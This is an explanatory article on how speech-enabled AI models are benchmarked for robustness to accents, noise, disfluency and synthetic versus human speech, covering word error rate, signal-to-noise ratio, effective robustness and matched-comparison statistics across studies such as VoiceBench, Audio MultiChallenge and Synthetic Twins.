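# How well speech-enabled AI models cope with changes in spoken input, and how this is tested

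## What counts as a shift in spoken input, and how is its effect measured?

A speech-enabled AI model takes a spoken request and answers in text or speech. These models run phone assistants and customer-service lines, and people also ask them aloud to write programs. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a rule for scoring the answers. The audio in a benchmark usually comes from text-to-speech (TTS) software, which turns written text into a synthetic voice, mostly because recording people is expensive. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an early broad test of voice assistants, used TTS for most of its requests for this reason.

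Synthetic speech of this kind is clean and fluent, but the people who later use the model speak with accents, use cheap microphones, talk in noisy kitchens and change their minds halfway through a sentence. A robust model answers about as well when the speech changes in these ways.

### From mouth to answer

Suppose a woman in her kitchen asks her phone, "What time does the last train to Leeds leave tonight?" Her voice differs from the voice in a benchmark in accent, pitch and pace, and she may say "the last bus, I mean, the last train". Researchers call a self-correction like this a disfluency, a term that also covers repetitions, false starts and fillers such as "um".

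The kitchen then changes the sound. A running tap adds noise, and hard walls create echoes that overlap the next syllable. Engineers call this reverberation and measure it as the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels after its source stops. If the phone is on the far counter, her speech reaches it weaker, and also duller because high frequencies, which distinguish an "s" from an "f", fade faster than low ones.

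The microphone turns air pressure into a stream of numbers. It can only record sound up to a certain level, so if someone shouts close to it, the device cuts off the peaks of the wave, which is known as clipping. On a phone call, the line also compresses the stream. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which tests customer-service agents over simulated phone calls, uses the telephone standard G.711 at 8,000 samples a second, a rate that cannot carry anything above 4,000 hertz. Its more realistic setting also drops about 2% of the audio, as a bad connection would.

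The remaining audio goes to a speech encoder, which converts it into numerical features. The best-known encoder belongs to Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper resamples all audio to 16,000 samples a second, cuts it into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, and records how much energy each window holds in 80 frequency bands. A neural network then processes this grid, in which her accent, the tap and the echo are mixed in the same cells without labels.

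From here, systems take one of two routes. A pipeline transcribes the speech and passes the text to a language model. This text carries no tone of voice or pauses, and if the recogniser writes "fast train" for "last train", the language model has only the wrong words to work from. An end-to-end model sends the encoder's output straight into the language model, with no transcript in between. The two designs can still share components. Five of the seven open end-to-end models that Chen and colleagues tested use a Whisper encoder, as did the pipelines in their study.

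Some dictation tools add a further step, in which a language model tidies the transcript before sending it on. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, imitated that step on written test questions. The most aggressive version, which condensed each question into terse textbook form, reduced five language models' accuracy by about 24% relative to the original wording. Part of that loss occurred because some rewrites changed the question's meaning, but accuracy still fell by about 15% on questions that kept their meaning. Variation can therefore enter even after speech has been transcribed, at a step the developer fully controls.

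### Word errors and decibels

The standard measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). It compares the transcript with what the person said and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), divided by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

WER weighs every word equally, whether or not an error changes the meaning. The train question has ten words. A transcript with "fast" in place of "last" has one substitution, a WER of 10%, and will probably get her the wrong train. "What time does a last train to Leeds leave the night" has two substitutions and an insertion, a WER of 30%, but most language models would answer it correctly. WER also counts harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spelling and spacing before counting errors cut WER by up to half on several datasets. Because inserted words count as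 errors, WER can exceed 100%.

For a voice assistant, the answer matters more than the transcript, so researchers also score the answer. They mark it right or wrong, grade it from 1 to 5, or check whether the agent finished the task. A model that recognizes speech well can still answer poorly. Qwen2-Audio, an end-to-end model, had matched or beaten Whisper on recognition tests, but its overall score dropped from 64.6 to 55.4 when Chen and colleagues gave it requests as speech instead of text.

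Noise has its own unit. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the background sound on a logarithmic scale:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power), in decibels (dB)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the noise is as powerful as the voice. At 10 dB the voice is ten times as powerful as the noise, and at 20 dB a hundred times. A claim that a model "handles noise" means little without this ratio. When Radford and colleagues mixed pub chatter into clean recordings, many rival recognisers made fewer errors than Whisper at 40 dB, where the chatter is barely audible, but Whisper made the fewest errors below 10 dB.

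### A different sound, or a different request

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training or test data and the inputs it receives in use. For speech, the term covers changes in how a request sounds and changes in what people ask for, which need separate treatment. If a synthetic voice and a woman in her kitchen ask the same question about a train, the correct answer is the same, so any loss of accuracy is a failure of the model. But people who talk to a machine also ask for different things than people who type, and a change in score for that reason may only reflect harder or easier questions.

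The second difference is large. *Searching by Talking* (Guy, 2016) compared 500,000 spoken searches on Yahoo's mobile app with 500,000 typed ones from the same six months of 2015. Spoken searches averaged 4.2 words and typed ones 3.2, and 34.5% of spoken searches had five or more words, compared with 21.2% of typed ones. Spoken searches brought up the box that shows the local time more than five times as often, and they were more often about recipes and maps, while typed searches were more often for celebrities' names. The difference in length is less certain than it looks, because an earlier study at Google found that spoken searches were shorter. A later log analysis, *The characteristics of voice search*, found that people speak their searches more often when they are out, so changes in what they ask for tend to coincide with changes in background noise.

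Conversation with today's models shows the same pattern. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sorted spoken prompts by type from a comparison of voice models on Scale AI's chat platform. About 40% were chitchat, 33% were open questions, and each kind of technical task made up less than 3%, whereas text prompts lean towards coding and reasoning. The median prompt lasted 11 seconds, but the platform had excluded prompts under five seconds, so typical speech to these models is probably shorter.

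Spoken input can also shift in wording, because people phrase the same question differently when they say it aloud. To isolate this from sound, Hu and colleagues had a language model rewrite test questions as a person might speak them, then gave the results to other models as text. Casual spoken phrasing reduced accuracy by 7.4% of its original value, and the phrasing of a prepared talk reduced it by 4.1%. The spoken-style changes reduced accuracy more than typing errors did in arithmetic and programming, where the model has to construct an answer, but there was no difference between the two on multiple-choice questions. A benchmark of spoken multiple-choice questions can therefore miss a weakness that appears when users ask a model to work something out.

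### Five ways to run the test

Researchers have five main designs, and they differ in how much they hold fixed.

Adding distortion to a clean recording gives the tester the most control. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) applies 114 perturbations to professional recordings of audiobooks and TED talks, including real background noise at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, echoes from real and simulated rooms, and changes of speed and pitch. Chen and colleagues did something similar for voice assistants, filtering out high frequencies to imitate distance and deleting stretches of audio to imitate a bad connection. Because the speaker, words and original recording stay the same, any extra errors must come from the distortion, and the tester can increase it until the model fails. The test is somewhat artificial, because people raise their voices and slow down in a loud room, and adding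 noise to a calm studio recording doesn't reproduce those changes.

A second design, the matched comparison, presents the same requests in two audio versions with different voices. Chen and colleagues took 200 questions that volunteers had recorded on their own devices and used TTS software to generate a second version. All six models they compared scored higher on the synthetic version, and Scale AI found the same for most models on longer conversations. TTS can also vary age, speed or accent without changing the words. However, synthetic accented speech tends to drift back towards standard English, which makes the test too easy.

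People can also do the re-voicing. In *Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026), 19 speakers used their own phones and laptops to record themselves reading instructions in 11 languages, and the researchers compared each spoken instruction with its typed version. With spoken instructions, Qwen2.5-Omni's translation score fell from 81.4 to 71.0 out of 100, but its score for summarising text fell by only about one point. When asked to transcribe a recording, Phi-4 Multimodal had a WER of 17% with typed instructions and 332% with spoken ones, which means its output was mostly not a transcript. Bad audio is an unlikely cause, since Whisper transcribed the spoken instructions with a WER of about 13%. However, the speakers were reading from a script, and they would have worded the instructions differently on their own.

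Collections of recordings from varied real speakers are more realistic. The SD-QA dataset contains spoken questions in 11 regional accents of English, and other collections contain meetings and dinner parties. The accents and noise in these recordings are real, but several factors vary at once. If a model does badly on Common Voice, a public collection that volunteers record at home, the cause might be the accent, the microphone, street noise or a mispronounced word, and Shah and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which. To address this, they kept only the accented recordings that passed a threshold for sound quality. Less commonly, meetings are recorded with one microphone near the speaker and another across the room, which allows a matched comparison in which all the sound is real.

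None of these designs includes a conversation. To test agents in conversation under controlled conditions, Ray and colleagues built a simulated caller. A language model plays the customer, text-to-speech gives it one of seven voices, and software adds street noise, coughs, interruptions and the effects of a phone line. The agent has to complete one of 278 tasks, such as exchanging an order, and a program then checks the company's database to see whether it succeeded. The researchers can switch accents, noise or interruptions on separately and replay the same noise at the same moments for every agent. But the simulated caller has a perfect memory and more patience than real customers, and its accents are synthetic. It also makes mistakes. In 14 of 91 failed calls that two people reviewed, the simulator made the first serious error.

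Researchers have almost no control over the input when models are tested in live use. On the platform that Gosai and colleagues studied, people talk to a voice model about whatever they like, and on fewer than 5% of their prompts they receive answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Their votes are used to rank the models. The requests, accents and rooms are real, but there is no clean copy of the same request to compare with. The company reports about 12% more failures of audio understanding in the quarter of recordings with the lowest SNR. This is a correlation, and noise may not be the cause. Noisy prompts may also be shorter, or more often in a language the model handles badly, and in the same data short prompts cause problems by themselves.

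Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes one test that falls in between, with a real voice and room but a fixed task. A person receives a scenario, such as booking a dental appointment, calls each of two anonymous models live and picks a winner.

Controlled tests make it easier to identify what caused a change in performance, while realistic tests give a better estimate of what users will experience. Results on the first kind may not predict results on the second. The best evidence comes from image recognition, where Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added blur or simulated fog, was at most a weak predictor of robustness to new photographs taken in the ordinary way. Speech may behave differently,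 but that can't be assumed, and the two kinds of test have already disagreed in speech recognition. Nvidia's Canary model ranked first on a public leaderboard built from real recordings but fifth in *Speech Robust Bench*, where the top model was a large version of Whisper that ranked tenth on the leaderboard. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that their benchmark is more rigorous, but it could equally reflect which conditions they included. Much of Canary's drop came from special effects, a category that includes chorus and tremolo, which few people use when talking to a speech system.

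### How big is the drop?

There are several ways to compare a model's scores on clean and shifted speech, including the absolute drop and the relative drop. The absolute drop is the clean score minus the shifted score, in percentage points. The relative drop divides that difference by the clean score, so a fall from 50% to 40% is an absolute drop of 10 points and a relative drop of 20%.

Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, starts from the observation that models with better standard scores usually do better under shift as well. It therefore asks whether a model does better than its standard score predicts. The researcher tests many ordinary models on both sets, fits a curve β that predicts the shifted score from the standard one, and subtracts:

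effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(standard accuracy)

An ordinary model scores about zero. (The same paper defines a "relative robustness", which is something else again: the gain in shifted accuracy that a model gets from a particular fix.)

The three measures may not agree. This example uses two invented models and assumes that tests of many others gave the line β(x) = 1.2x − 32, with x in per cent.

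| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean speech | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on shifted speech | 72% | 45% |
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 15 points |
| Relative drop | 20% | 25% |
| Shifted accuracy predicted by the line | 76% | 40% |
| Effective robustness | −4 points | +5 points |

Model B looks more robust by absolute drop and effective robustness, while model A looks more robust by relative drop. Model A is still the better choice for a noisy kitchen because it gets 72% of the answers right there.

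Which of two real systems seems less robust can depend on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original score. When Ray and colleagues had their simulated callers interrupt, cough and murmur "mm-hmm", Google's agent fell from completing 45% of retail tasks to 33%, and OpenAI's from 71% to 57%. OpenAI's agent lost more percentage points (14 against 11, calculated before rounding), but Google's lost a larger share of its original score (about 25% against 20%).

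Effective robustness would be a fairer way to settle such cases, but it requires results from many models. Taori and colleagues fitted their curve to 78 standard models, and the fit still ranged from nearly perfect on one test set to rather loose on another. Three voice agents are too few to fit a curve. All of these measures also break down near the bottom of the scale. Several models in *VoiceBench* scored around 25% on spoken four-option questions, which is the level of guessing, so their scores have almost no room to fall when noise is added.

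A higher WER is worse, so Shah and colleagues subtract the clean WER from the WER under distortion to get the absolute increase. A relative measure would make the best recognisers look fragile, because a rise from 2% to 4% doubles the errors even though the user may not notice.

### How Whisper changed the test

For years the standard test in English was LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading audiobooks. In 2015 Deep Speech 2 reached a WER of 5.3% on its clean portion, below the 5.8% its developers measured for human transcribers, and by 2021 the record was 1.4%. Yet on other recordings, recognisers trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a person. Radford and colleagues argued that the comparison had been unfair because the machines had trained on speech from the same collection and the human had not. They trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet,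 then tested it on standard datasets without using any of those datasets' own training material. On clean LibriSpeech it tied with an older model, wav2vec 2.0, at 2.7%. Across thirteen other test sets, which included phone calls, meetings and dinner parties, Whisper averaged 12.8% and the older model 29.3%, and Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average.

A survey, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), credits the scale and diversity of Whisper's training data. Diversity probably mattered more than scale. A medium-sized Whisper trained on 8% of the data had an English word error rate of 10.9%, compared with 9.9% when trained on all of it, and Shah and colleagues found little relation between hours of training audio and robustness across many recognisers. Testing recognisers on many datasets has since become normal, but it has not settled how well voice assistants cope with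 changes in spoken input. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) reports that word error rates are still falling and scores on many established voice benchmarks are close to their ceiling, while real conversations with the same models continue to disappoint.

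## Do models do better on synthetic speech than on human recordings?

Models usually do better on synthetic speech, though for most the difference is small. The evidence comes from comparing human recordings with TTS versions of the same requests.

Besides saving money, TTS can put the same words into any voice, which some tests require. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared household assistant keeps one person's secrets from another. This required the follow-up question in both the secret owner's voice and a stranger's. The researchers used 200 synthetic voices for each of two languages to produce almost 33 hours of audio, without asking anyone to reveal a real secret.

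Developers usually check synthetic audio, but the checks don't show that it is as hard to understand as human speech. For *S³-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific voice assistants, four listeners judged 400 sampled clips and found 98% to 100% of them phonetically accurate. Garbled technical terms are therefore unlikely to cause wrong answers, but a correctly pronounced clip can still be easier to understand than a person. Wang and colleagues discarded clips that scored poorly for sound quality or that Whisper transcribed badly. Such a filter makes a synthetic test easier by removing the clips that a model is most likely to mishear, which doesn't happen with the speech of real users.

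Synthetic voices also differ in how human they sound. *The State Of TTS* (2025) measured how often listeners mistake a synthetic voice for a person. Listeners judged commercial systems to be human almost as often as they did real recordings, while open-source systems still struggled with natural conversation.

### The same questions from people and from software

*VoiceBench* contains 6,783 requests in eight sets. Chen and colleagues started from existing text benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and safety. Three people removed items that are awkward to say aloud, such as programming tasks. GPT-4o rewrote special characters as speakable words, Google's TTS service read the results aloud, and the team checked them by hand. Human speakers recorded about a quarter of the requests.

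The matched comparison used 200 Common Voice questions from CommonEval, one of the human sets. A language model scored the answers to the human and synthetic versions on a scale of 1 to 5.

| System | Human recordings | Synthetic speech | Gain | Agreement on single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline (Whisper and Llama) | 4.04 | 4.22 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| DiVA | 3.54 | 3.64 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.46 | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
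| Qwen2-Audio | 3.43 | 3.46 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| VITA | 2.15 | 3.21 | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| Mini-Omni | 2.02 | 2.23 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Five of the six systems gained an average of only 0.15 points on synthetic speech, but VITA's score rose by half. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is VITA's speech encoder, which was trained on much less audio than the Whisper encoders in the other five. That is plausible, but VITA was the only system without Whisper, so the comparison can't separate the encoder's effect from that of VITA's other differences.

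The two versions ranked the systems almost identically. Kendall's tau measures this by taking every pair of systems, subtracting the pairs in reversed order from the pairs in the same order, and dividing by the total. Six systems make 15 pairs, so the reported value of 0.87 means that 14 pairs kept their order and one switched:

τ = (14 − 1) / 15 = 0.87

DiVA and LLaMA-Omni, which were 0.08 points apart on human recordings, switched places. Most other pairs were unlikely to switch because the scores ranged from about 2 to 4. A synthetic test can therefore separate a good system from a poor one, but this result gives little reason to trust it to rank systems with similar scores.

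The last column of the table is a rank correlation (Spearman's). It would be 1 if a system's scores ranked the questions in the same order in both versions, and 0 if there were no relation. Values of 0.39 to 0.71 look low, but a second experiment in the same paper found similar correlations between synthetic voices. Chen and colleagues had five synthetic voices read another 199 questions: a man's and a woman's voice from Google, the same from CosyVoice, and one from MeloTTS. Scores on single questions correlated at 0.58 on average between one synthetic voice and another, compared with 0.60 between human and synthetic speech in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but any change of voice appears to alter which questions a system does best on. This is probably because the models' answers vary and a five-point scale is coarse, rather than because human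 speech makes different questions hard. VITA is again the exception, with a lower correlation between human and synthetic speech (0.39) than between synthetic voices (0.52).

The choice of synthetic voice also affected the scores. LLaMA-Omni ranked second of the six systems with Google's female voice (4.03) and fourth with MeloTTS (3.54). For four of the six, the score gap between the best and worst synthetic voices was larger than the gap between human and synthetic speech. Human recordings are as realistic as speech can be, yet they produced lower scores than synthetic speech. The high scores on Google's voices therefore show only that the models understand these voices easily, although Chen and colleagues take the scores as a sign that the voices are realistic.

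### Unscripted conversations, spoken again by a machine

The CommonEval volunteers were reading aloud. To test spontaneous speech, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2026) collected 452 unscripted conversations at Scale AI for *Audio MultiChallenge*. They built the set in two stages.

In the first stage, software looked for weaknesses in a target model, either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each attempt, it drew a skill to attack, a topic and a persona from prepared lists. A planning model devised a strategy, a second model wrote a user's lines, and TTS software voiced them. The conversation continued until the target made a mistake or the conversation reached its maximum length. The planner then summarized each successful strategy in a short brief.

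In the second stage, 47 people talked to the same two models. They could use a brief as a starting point, and did so in about 65% of attempts, but had to put it in their own words. Each conversation lasted three to eight turns and ended when the model failed at the chosen skill. The skills were remembering earlier details, following instructions, staying consistent and keeping up with a speaker's changes of mind. The speaker then wrote pass-or-fail criteria for the final answer, such as whether a shopping list includes the oat milk that replaced the milk. Reviewers checked the conversations, the audio and the criteria.

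When another model takes the test, it receives the whole conversation up to and including the last request, and answers only that request. It passes if a judge model finds that the answer meets every criterion.

For the matched comparison, Gosai and colleagues excluded 67 conversations that depended on background sounds or tone of voice, or that contained interruptions. Whisper transcribed the other 385, and a text-to-speech model from OpenAI read the user's side aloud. Some models appear twice in the results because they can reply in either text or speech. The last column is based on the whole numbers of tasks that the percentages correspond to.

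| Model | Output | Human recordings | Synthetic speech | Change in tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Text | 55.58% | 56.62% | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 47.53% | 49.09% | +6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | Text | 41.56% | 42.86% | +5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 25.97% | 27.79% | +7 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | Text | 27.27% | 28.05% | +3 |
| GPT-4o Mini Audio Preview | Text | 15.84% | 17.92% | +8 |
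| GPT Realtime | Text | 24.16% | 29.35% | +20 |
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | Audio | 24.42% | 23.64% | −3 |
| GPT-4o Mini Audio Preview | Audio | 14.03% | 13.77% | −1 |
| GPT Realtime | Audio | 20.52% | 20.00% | −2 |

Gosai and colleagues report that models replying in text did a relative 7.5% better on synthetic speech than on human recordings. This is the plain average of seven relative changes, so a few extra passes by a weak model count heavily. GPT-4o Mini, for example, passed eight more tasks, which counts as a 13.1% improvement. The models' passes add up to 916 on human recordings and 969 on synthetic speech, a gain of 5.8%, or 4.0% without GPT Realtime.

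The models that replied in speech did 2.5% worse on synthetic input, and Gosai and colleagues suggest that the models' training may have favoured human speech. But the difference is six tasks across three models, which could easily be chance. Unusually, GPT Realtime succeeded on 20 more tasks with synthetic input when it replied in text, but on two fewer when it replied in speech, although the input was the same. If its main difficulty had been understanding human speech, both scores should have improved.

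In the paper's results, all four Gemini models did better on synthetic speech than on human speech, although a post on Scale AI's blog by Siegel and the company's research team describes the top Gemini models as slightly better on human speech. GPT Realtime's score fell from 113 tasks with synthetic speech to 93 with human speech, a drop of 17.7%. The post gives the largest drop as 21.5%, which is the same 20-task difference divided by the lower score.

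### How strong is the evidence from 20 extra tasks?

GPT Realtime's result is the largest in the table, but 20 tasks out of 385 might still be luck. Checking this requires knowing how many tasks changed in each direction, which Gosai and colleagues do not report. The model may have newly passed 20 tasks and newly failed none, or newly passed 80 and newly failed 60.

McNemar's test is the standard method for matched pass-or-fail results. It ignores tasks with the same result in both versions, because they favour neither. Let b be the number of tasks that the model passed only on synthetic speech, and c the number that it passed only on human recordings. If the version made no difference, each changed task would be equally likely to fall into either group, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

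χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for calling a result significant. For GPT Realtime, b − c is 20, so the top of the fraction is 400 whatever happened. The result depends entirely on the number of changed tasks. These four cases are all compatible with the published scores:

| Passed only on synthetic (b) | Passed only on human (c) | Changed tasks | χ² | Probability by chance |
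|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 | below 0.01% |
| 41 | 21 | 62 | 6.5 | 1% |
| 62 | 42 | 104 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 86 | 66 | 152 | 2.6 | 10% |

The bottom row assumes that passing a task in one version is unrelated to passing it in the other, which is unlikely because some tasks are harder than others. The second row assumes a correlation of 0.6 between the two results, based on the agreement on single questions in *VoiceBench*. That figure is a guess from a different test, but it suggests that GPT Realtime's gain is probably real.

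GPT Realtime's gain also warrants caution because it was the largest of ten changes, and the largest of ten is more likely to be a fluke than one chosen in advance. Under a common correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, the gain is significant only if 50 or fewer tasks changed.

The smaller gains can't be judged significant individually. Gemini 3 Pro gained four tasks, and even if no other tasks changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. All seven text results moved in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of a real difference. This would happen by chance one time in 64 if the results were independent, but they aren't, because the models heard the same synthetic clips and come from only two companies. Publishing b and c, the numbers of tasks that changed in each direction, for each model would resolve most of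 this uncertainty, and Scale AI presumably has the data.

Even if the gain is real, it is about as large as the improvement from one model update. On Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses the human recordings of all 452 conversations, GPT Realtime scored 23.45% with text output and its successor, GPT Realtime 1.5, scored 29.87%.

### Was it the voice?

Gosai and colleagues point out that transcription and TTS do not fully reproduce the hesitations and unintelligible stretches in the original conversations, so the synthetic version was slower and more orderly. Some of the gain may come from this tidying rather than from the quality of the synthetic voice. A TTS test made from written text would be tidy in the same way.

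If tidying were the main cause, models should gain most in conversations where people correct themselves. Models replying in text did, with their pass rate on changes of mind rising from 30.24% to 33.70%, a relative gain of 11.5%, compared with 2.4% to 4.9% for the other three skills. But models replying in speech had their largest relative loss on this skill, falling from 14.89% to 12.94%. When Gosai and colleagues gave three Gemini models the Whisper transcripts as text, two did worse than on the original recordings, so tidier words alone did not help those two. Tidying is still probably part of the cause, and having people read the cleaned transcripts aloud could isolate its effect.

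The way the conversations were chosen might also matter. Each one is in the set because GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on the human recording. Suppose some failures happened because the speaker mumbled a key word. A synthetic version would remove the mumble and the model would pass, so the set would exaggerate the advantage of synthetic speech. (Simple bad luck in the first attempt is less of a worry, because the scores on human recordings come from a new run.)

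The two models used for the selection gained less from synthetic speech than the others did, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. With text output, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed six more tasks on synthetic speech and GPT-4o Audio Preview passed three more, while the other five models averaged about nine more. Two features of the design also counter the bias. Speakers were supposed to avoid failures unrelated to the chosen skill, which probably excluded many simple mishearings, and many of the conversations used tricks that had already worked on synthetic speech. Selection therefore doesn't seem to have created the gap, but these conversations are deliberately difficult, and the gap may be larger or smaller for everyday requests.

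### Smaller comparisons

Three other teams checked their synthetic tests against human speech, with results that range from a clear gap to almost none.

The clearest gap appears in *VoxMind* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a voice agent that answers requests by calling software tools. On 150 requests, the agent chose the right tool 93.33% of the time with synthetic speech and 86.00% with human recordings. It filled in the details of the tool call correctly 67.33% of the time with synthetic speech and 60.67% with human recordings.

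However, 60 of the human clips were difficult on purpose. The speakers stuttered in 20, hesitated or corrected themselves in 20, and recorded 20 with noise such as traffic or office chatter. Liang and colleagues do not give separate scores for the 90 ordinary clips, so all 11 lost requests could come from the difficult ones. The agent was also trained on speech made with CosyVoice2, and the synthetic half of the test used CosyVoice, so that half was probably easier for it. The gap for ordinary speech is therefore likely to be smaller than seven points.

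Wang and colleagues had 18 volunteers record 586 utterances from the *VoxPrivacy* scripts. These were only a sample of the full synthetic test, so they might have differed from it in difficulty. The results of a text-only model, which don't depend on the audio, show that the two sets were about equally hard. When a speaker had told the assistant never to share a secret, this model kept it in 97.3% of English cases in the full set and 97.6% in the sample.

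On that task, five of the six speech models scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower with human speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 81.4% to 90.8% and overtook the model that Wang and colleagues had trained for the purpose. The ranking was otherwise the same. Results were more mixed on the harder tasks, where the assistant may reveal a secret only to its owner and has to recognise the owner's voice. In English, when speakers had asked for secrecy, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 66.1% to 60.1%, while the specially trained model rose from 83.9% to 87.7%. The sample was somewhat easier here, since the text-only model also rose by four points. Three open models scored around 50%, the level of guessing, on both kinds of audio, so human speech could hardly lower their scores.

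*Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of whether audio models give in to users who are wrong, found almost no gap in accuracy between synthetic and human speech. Three people each recorded the same 100 arithmetic word problems. GPT-4o Mini Audio Preview solved 95.00% of them with synthetic speech and an average of 95.67% with the human speakers. For Qwen2-Audio, the corresponding figures were 47.00% and 49.00%. Qwen2-Audio also had the smallest gap in *VoiceBench*, so it may be insensitive to the difference between synthetic and human speech. The test used only three speakers and a fixed script, and the researchers call for a broader check with more accents, microphones and rooms.

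These comparisons suggest that models do nearly as well on human recordings as on synthetic speech when someone reads a short question clearly. The gap is larger when the speech encoder is weak, the recording is noisy or the speaker hesitates.

### Where a recogniser separates the two

A model can process human and synthetic speech differently even when it gives the same answer to both. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026) examined this in a speech recogniser made from a speech encoder and a small Llama language model. They used recordings of phone calls between customers and agents, along with TTS versions of the same utterances.

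The language model has 28 layers, and each one turns the output of the layer before it into a new set of numbers. The researchers collected these numbers for human and synthetic clips and reduced them to two dimensions, so that every clip became a point on a map. They then estimated how densely each kind of clip covered the map and measured the overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p_human, p_synthetic)

Here p_human and p_synthetic are the two densities. An overlap of 0 means that human and synthetic speech occupy separate regions, and 1 means that their distributions are identical. The overlap was 0.23 at layers 3 and 14, and 0.78 at layer 28, the last layer. Human and synthetic speech are thus clearly separated in the early and middle layers, but most of that separation is gone by the time the model chooses its words. A second measure, which used all the dimensions, also showed almost no separation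 at the last layer.

This may help explain why strong models often answer both kinds of speech about equally well. However, the human clips were phone calls and the synthetic ones were clean, so the layers might be distinguishing phone audio from clean audio. To see which properties mattered, Labrak and colleagues altered the synthetic clips. Cutting them to the frequency range of a telephone raised the overlap at layer 14 only from 0.23 to 0.37, so the narrow range explains at most part of the difference. Raising the pitch by two semitones brought the overlap to 0.56, and adding white noise at 10 dB brought it to 0.68. The researchers emphasise pitch and timing, but in the early and middle layers, noise raised the overlap the most.

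They also added echoes measured in real rooms to the synthetic speech and used the result as training data. The echoes lowered the speech's automatic naturalness score from 4.36 to 1.34, below the phone calls' 2.08, but made it more useful for training. A recogniser trained only on the human calls had a WER of 8.68% on new calls. Adding clean synthetic speech to its training data left the WER almost unchanged at 8.74%, while adding the version with echoes reduced it to 8.01%. For this recogniser, clean TTS lacked the acoustic imperfections of a real recording, which a more natural-sounding voice would not have added.

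### When can synthetic speech replace human recordings?

A test that uses synthetic speech can rank models correctly and still give the wrong scores. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) measured rankings and scores separately, and also whether the same sentences were hard in synthetic and human speech. It tested transcription in Turkish, so the results may not carry over fully to voice assistants, but nobody has run a comparably detailed test on spoken answers.

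The researchers took 507 recordings from Common Voice and made several synthetic copies of each. The simplest used a stock voice from the TTS software. Others used a clone of the original speaker's voice, made from a different recording that appeared to be of the same person. The researchers could also match the original's recording channel, meaning its balance of frequencies, background noise, loudness and compression. They then ran 19 recognisers on the copies and the originals.

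To sum up how well a synthetic set estimates the true error rate, they calculated what it is worth in human recordings. Let W be a recogniser's WER on all the human recordings, W_S its WER on the synthetic set, and W_n its WER on n human recordings picked at random. The worth is the n at which the random sample is, on average, as far off as the synthetic set:

average of |W_n − W| = |W_S − W|

A synthetic set worth ten recordings is no better a guide to the error rate than ten random clips. These are some of the results, with the names of the TTS systems in the first column:

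| Synthetic version | Ranking (Kendall's tau) | Average error in WER | Agreement on hard sentences | Worth in recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voice | 0.80 | 5.3 points | 0.40 | 10 |
| XTTS, stock voice with channel | 0.86 | 2.2 points | 0.37 | 43 |
| VoxCPM2, cloned speaker | 0.85 | 9.3 points | 0.65 | 4 |
| Chatterbox, cloned speaker with channel | 0.91 | 1.9 points | 0.58 | 70 |

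Most often, synthetic speech gets rankings roughly right but not the scores themselves. The stock XTTS voice ranked the recognisers fairly well, although its error rates were off by more than five points. VoxCPM2's clones best predicted which sentences are hard, but they were so easy to understand that the set was only as useful as four recordings. In *VoiceBench*, VITA ranked just below Qwen2-Audio in both versions, but the gap was 1.28 points on human recordings and only 0.25 on synthetic speech. Someone choosing between the two from the synthetic scores would underestimate how far VITA trails with human speakers.

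The Chatterbox clones with the original channel came closest to reproducing both the models' ranking and their scores on human recordings, with a good ranking and an average error below two points. Adding the channel helps only if the synthetic speech is otherwise too easy. Chatterbox's stock voice was already about as hard as the human recordings, and adding the channel reduced its worth from 66 recordings to 21. Among the voice assistants, the arithmetic problems in *Hearing is Believing?* preserved both the order and the scores, but the comparison was between two models almost 50 points apart.

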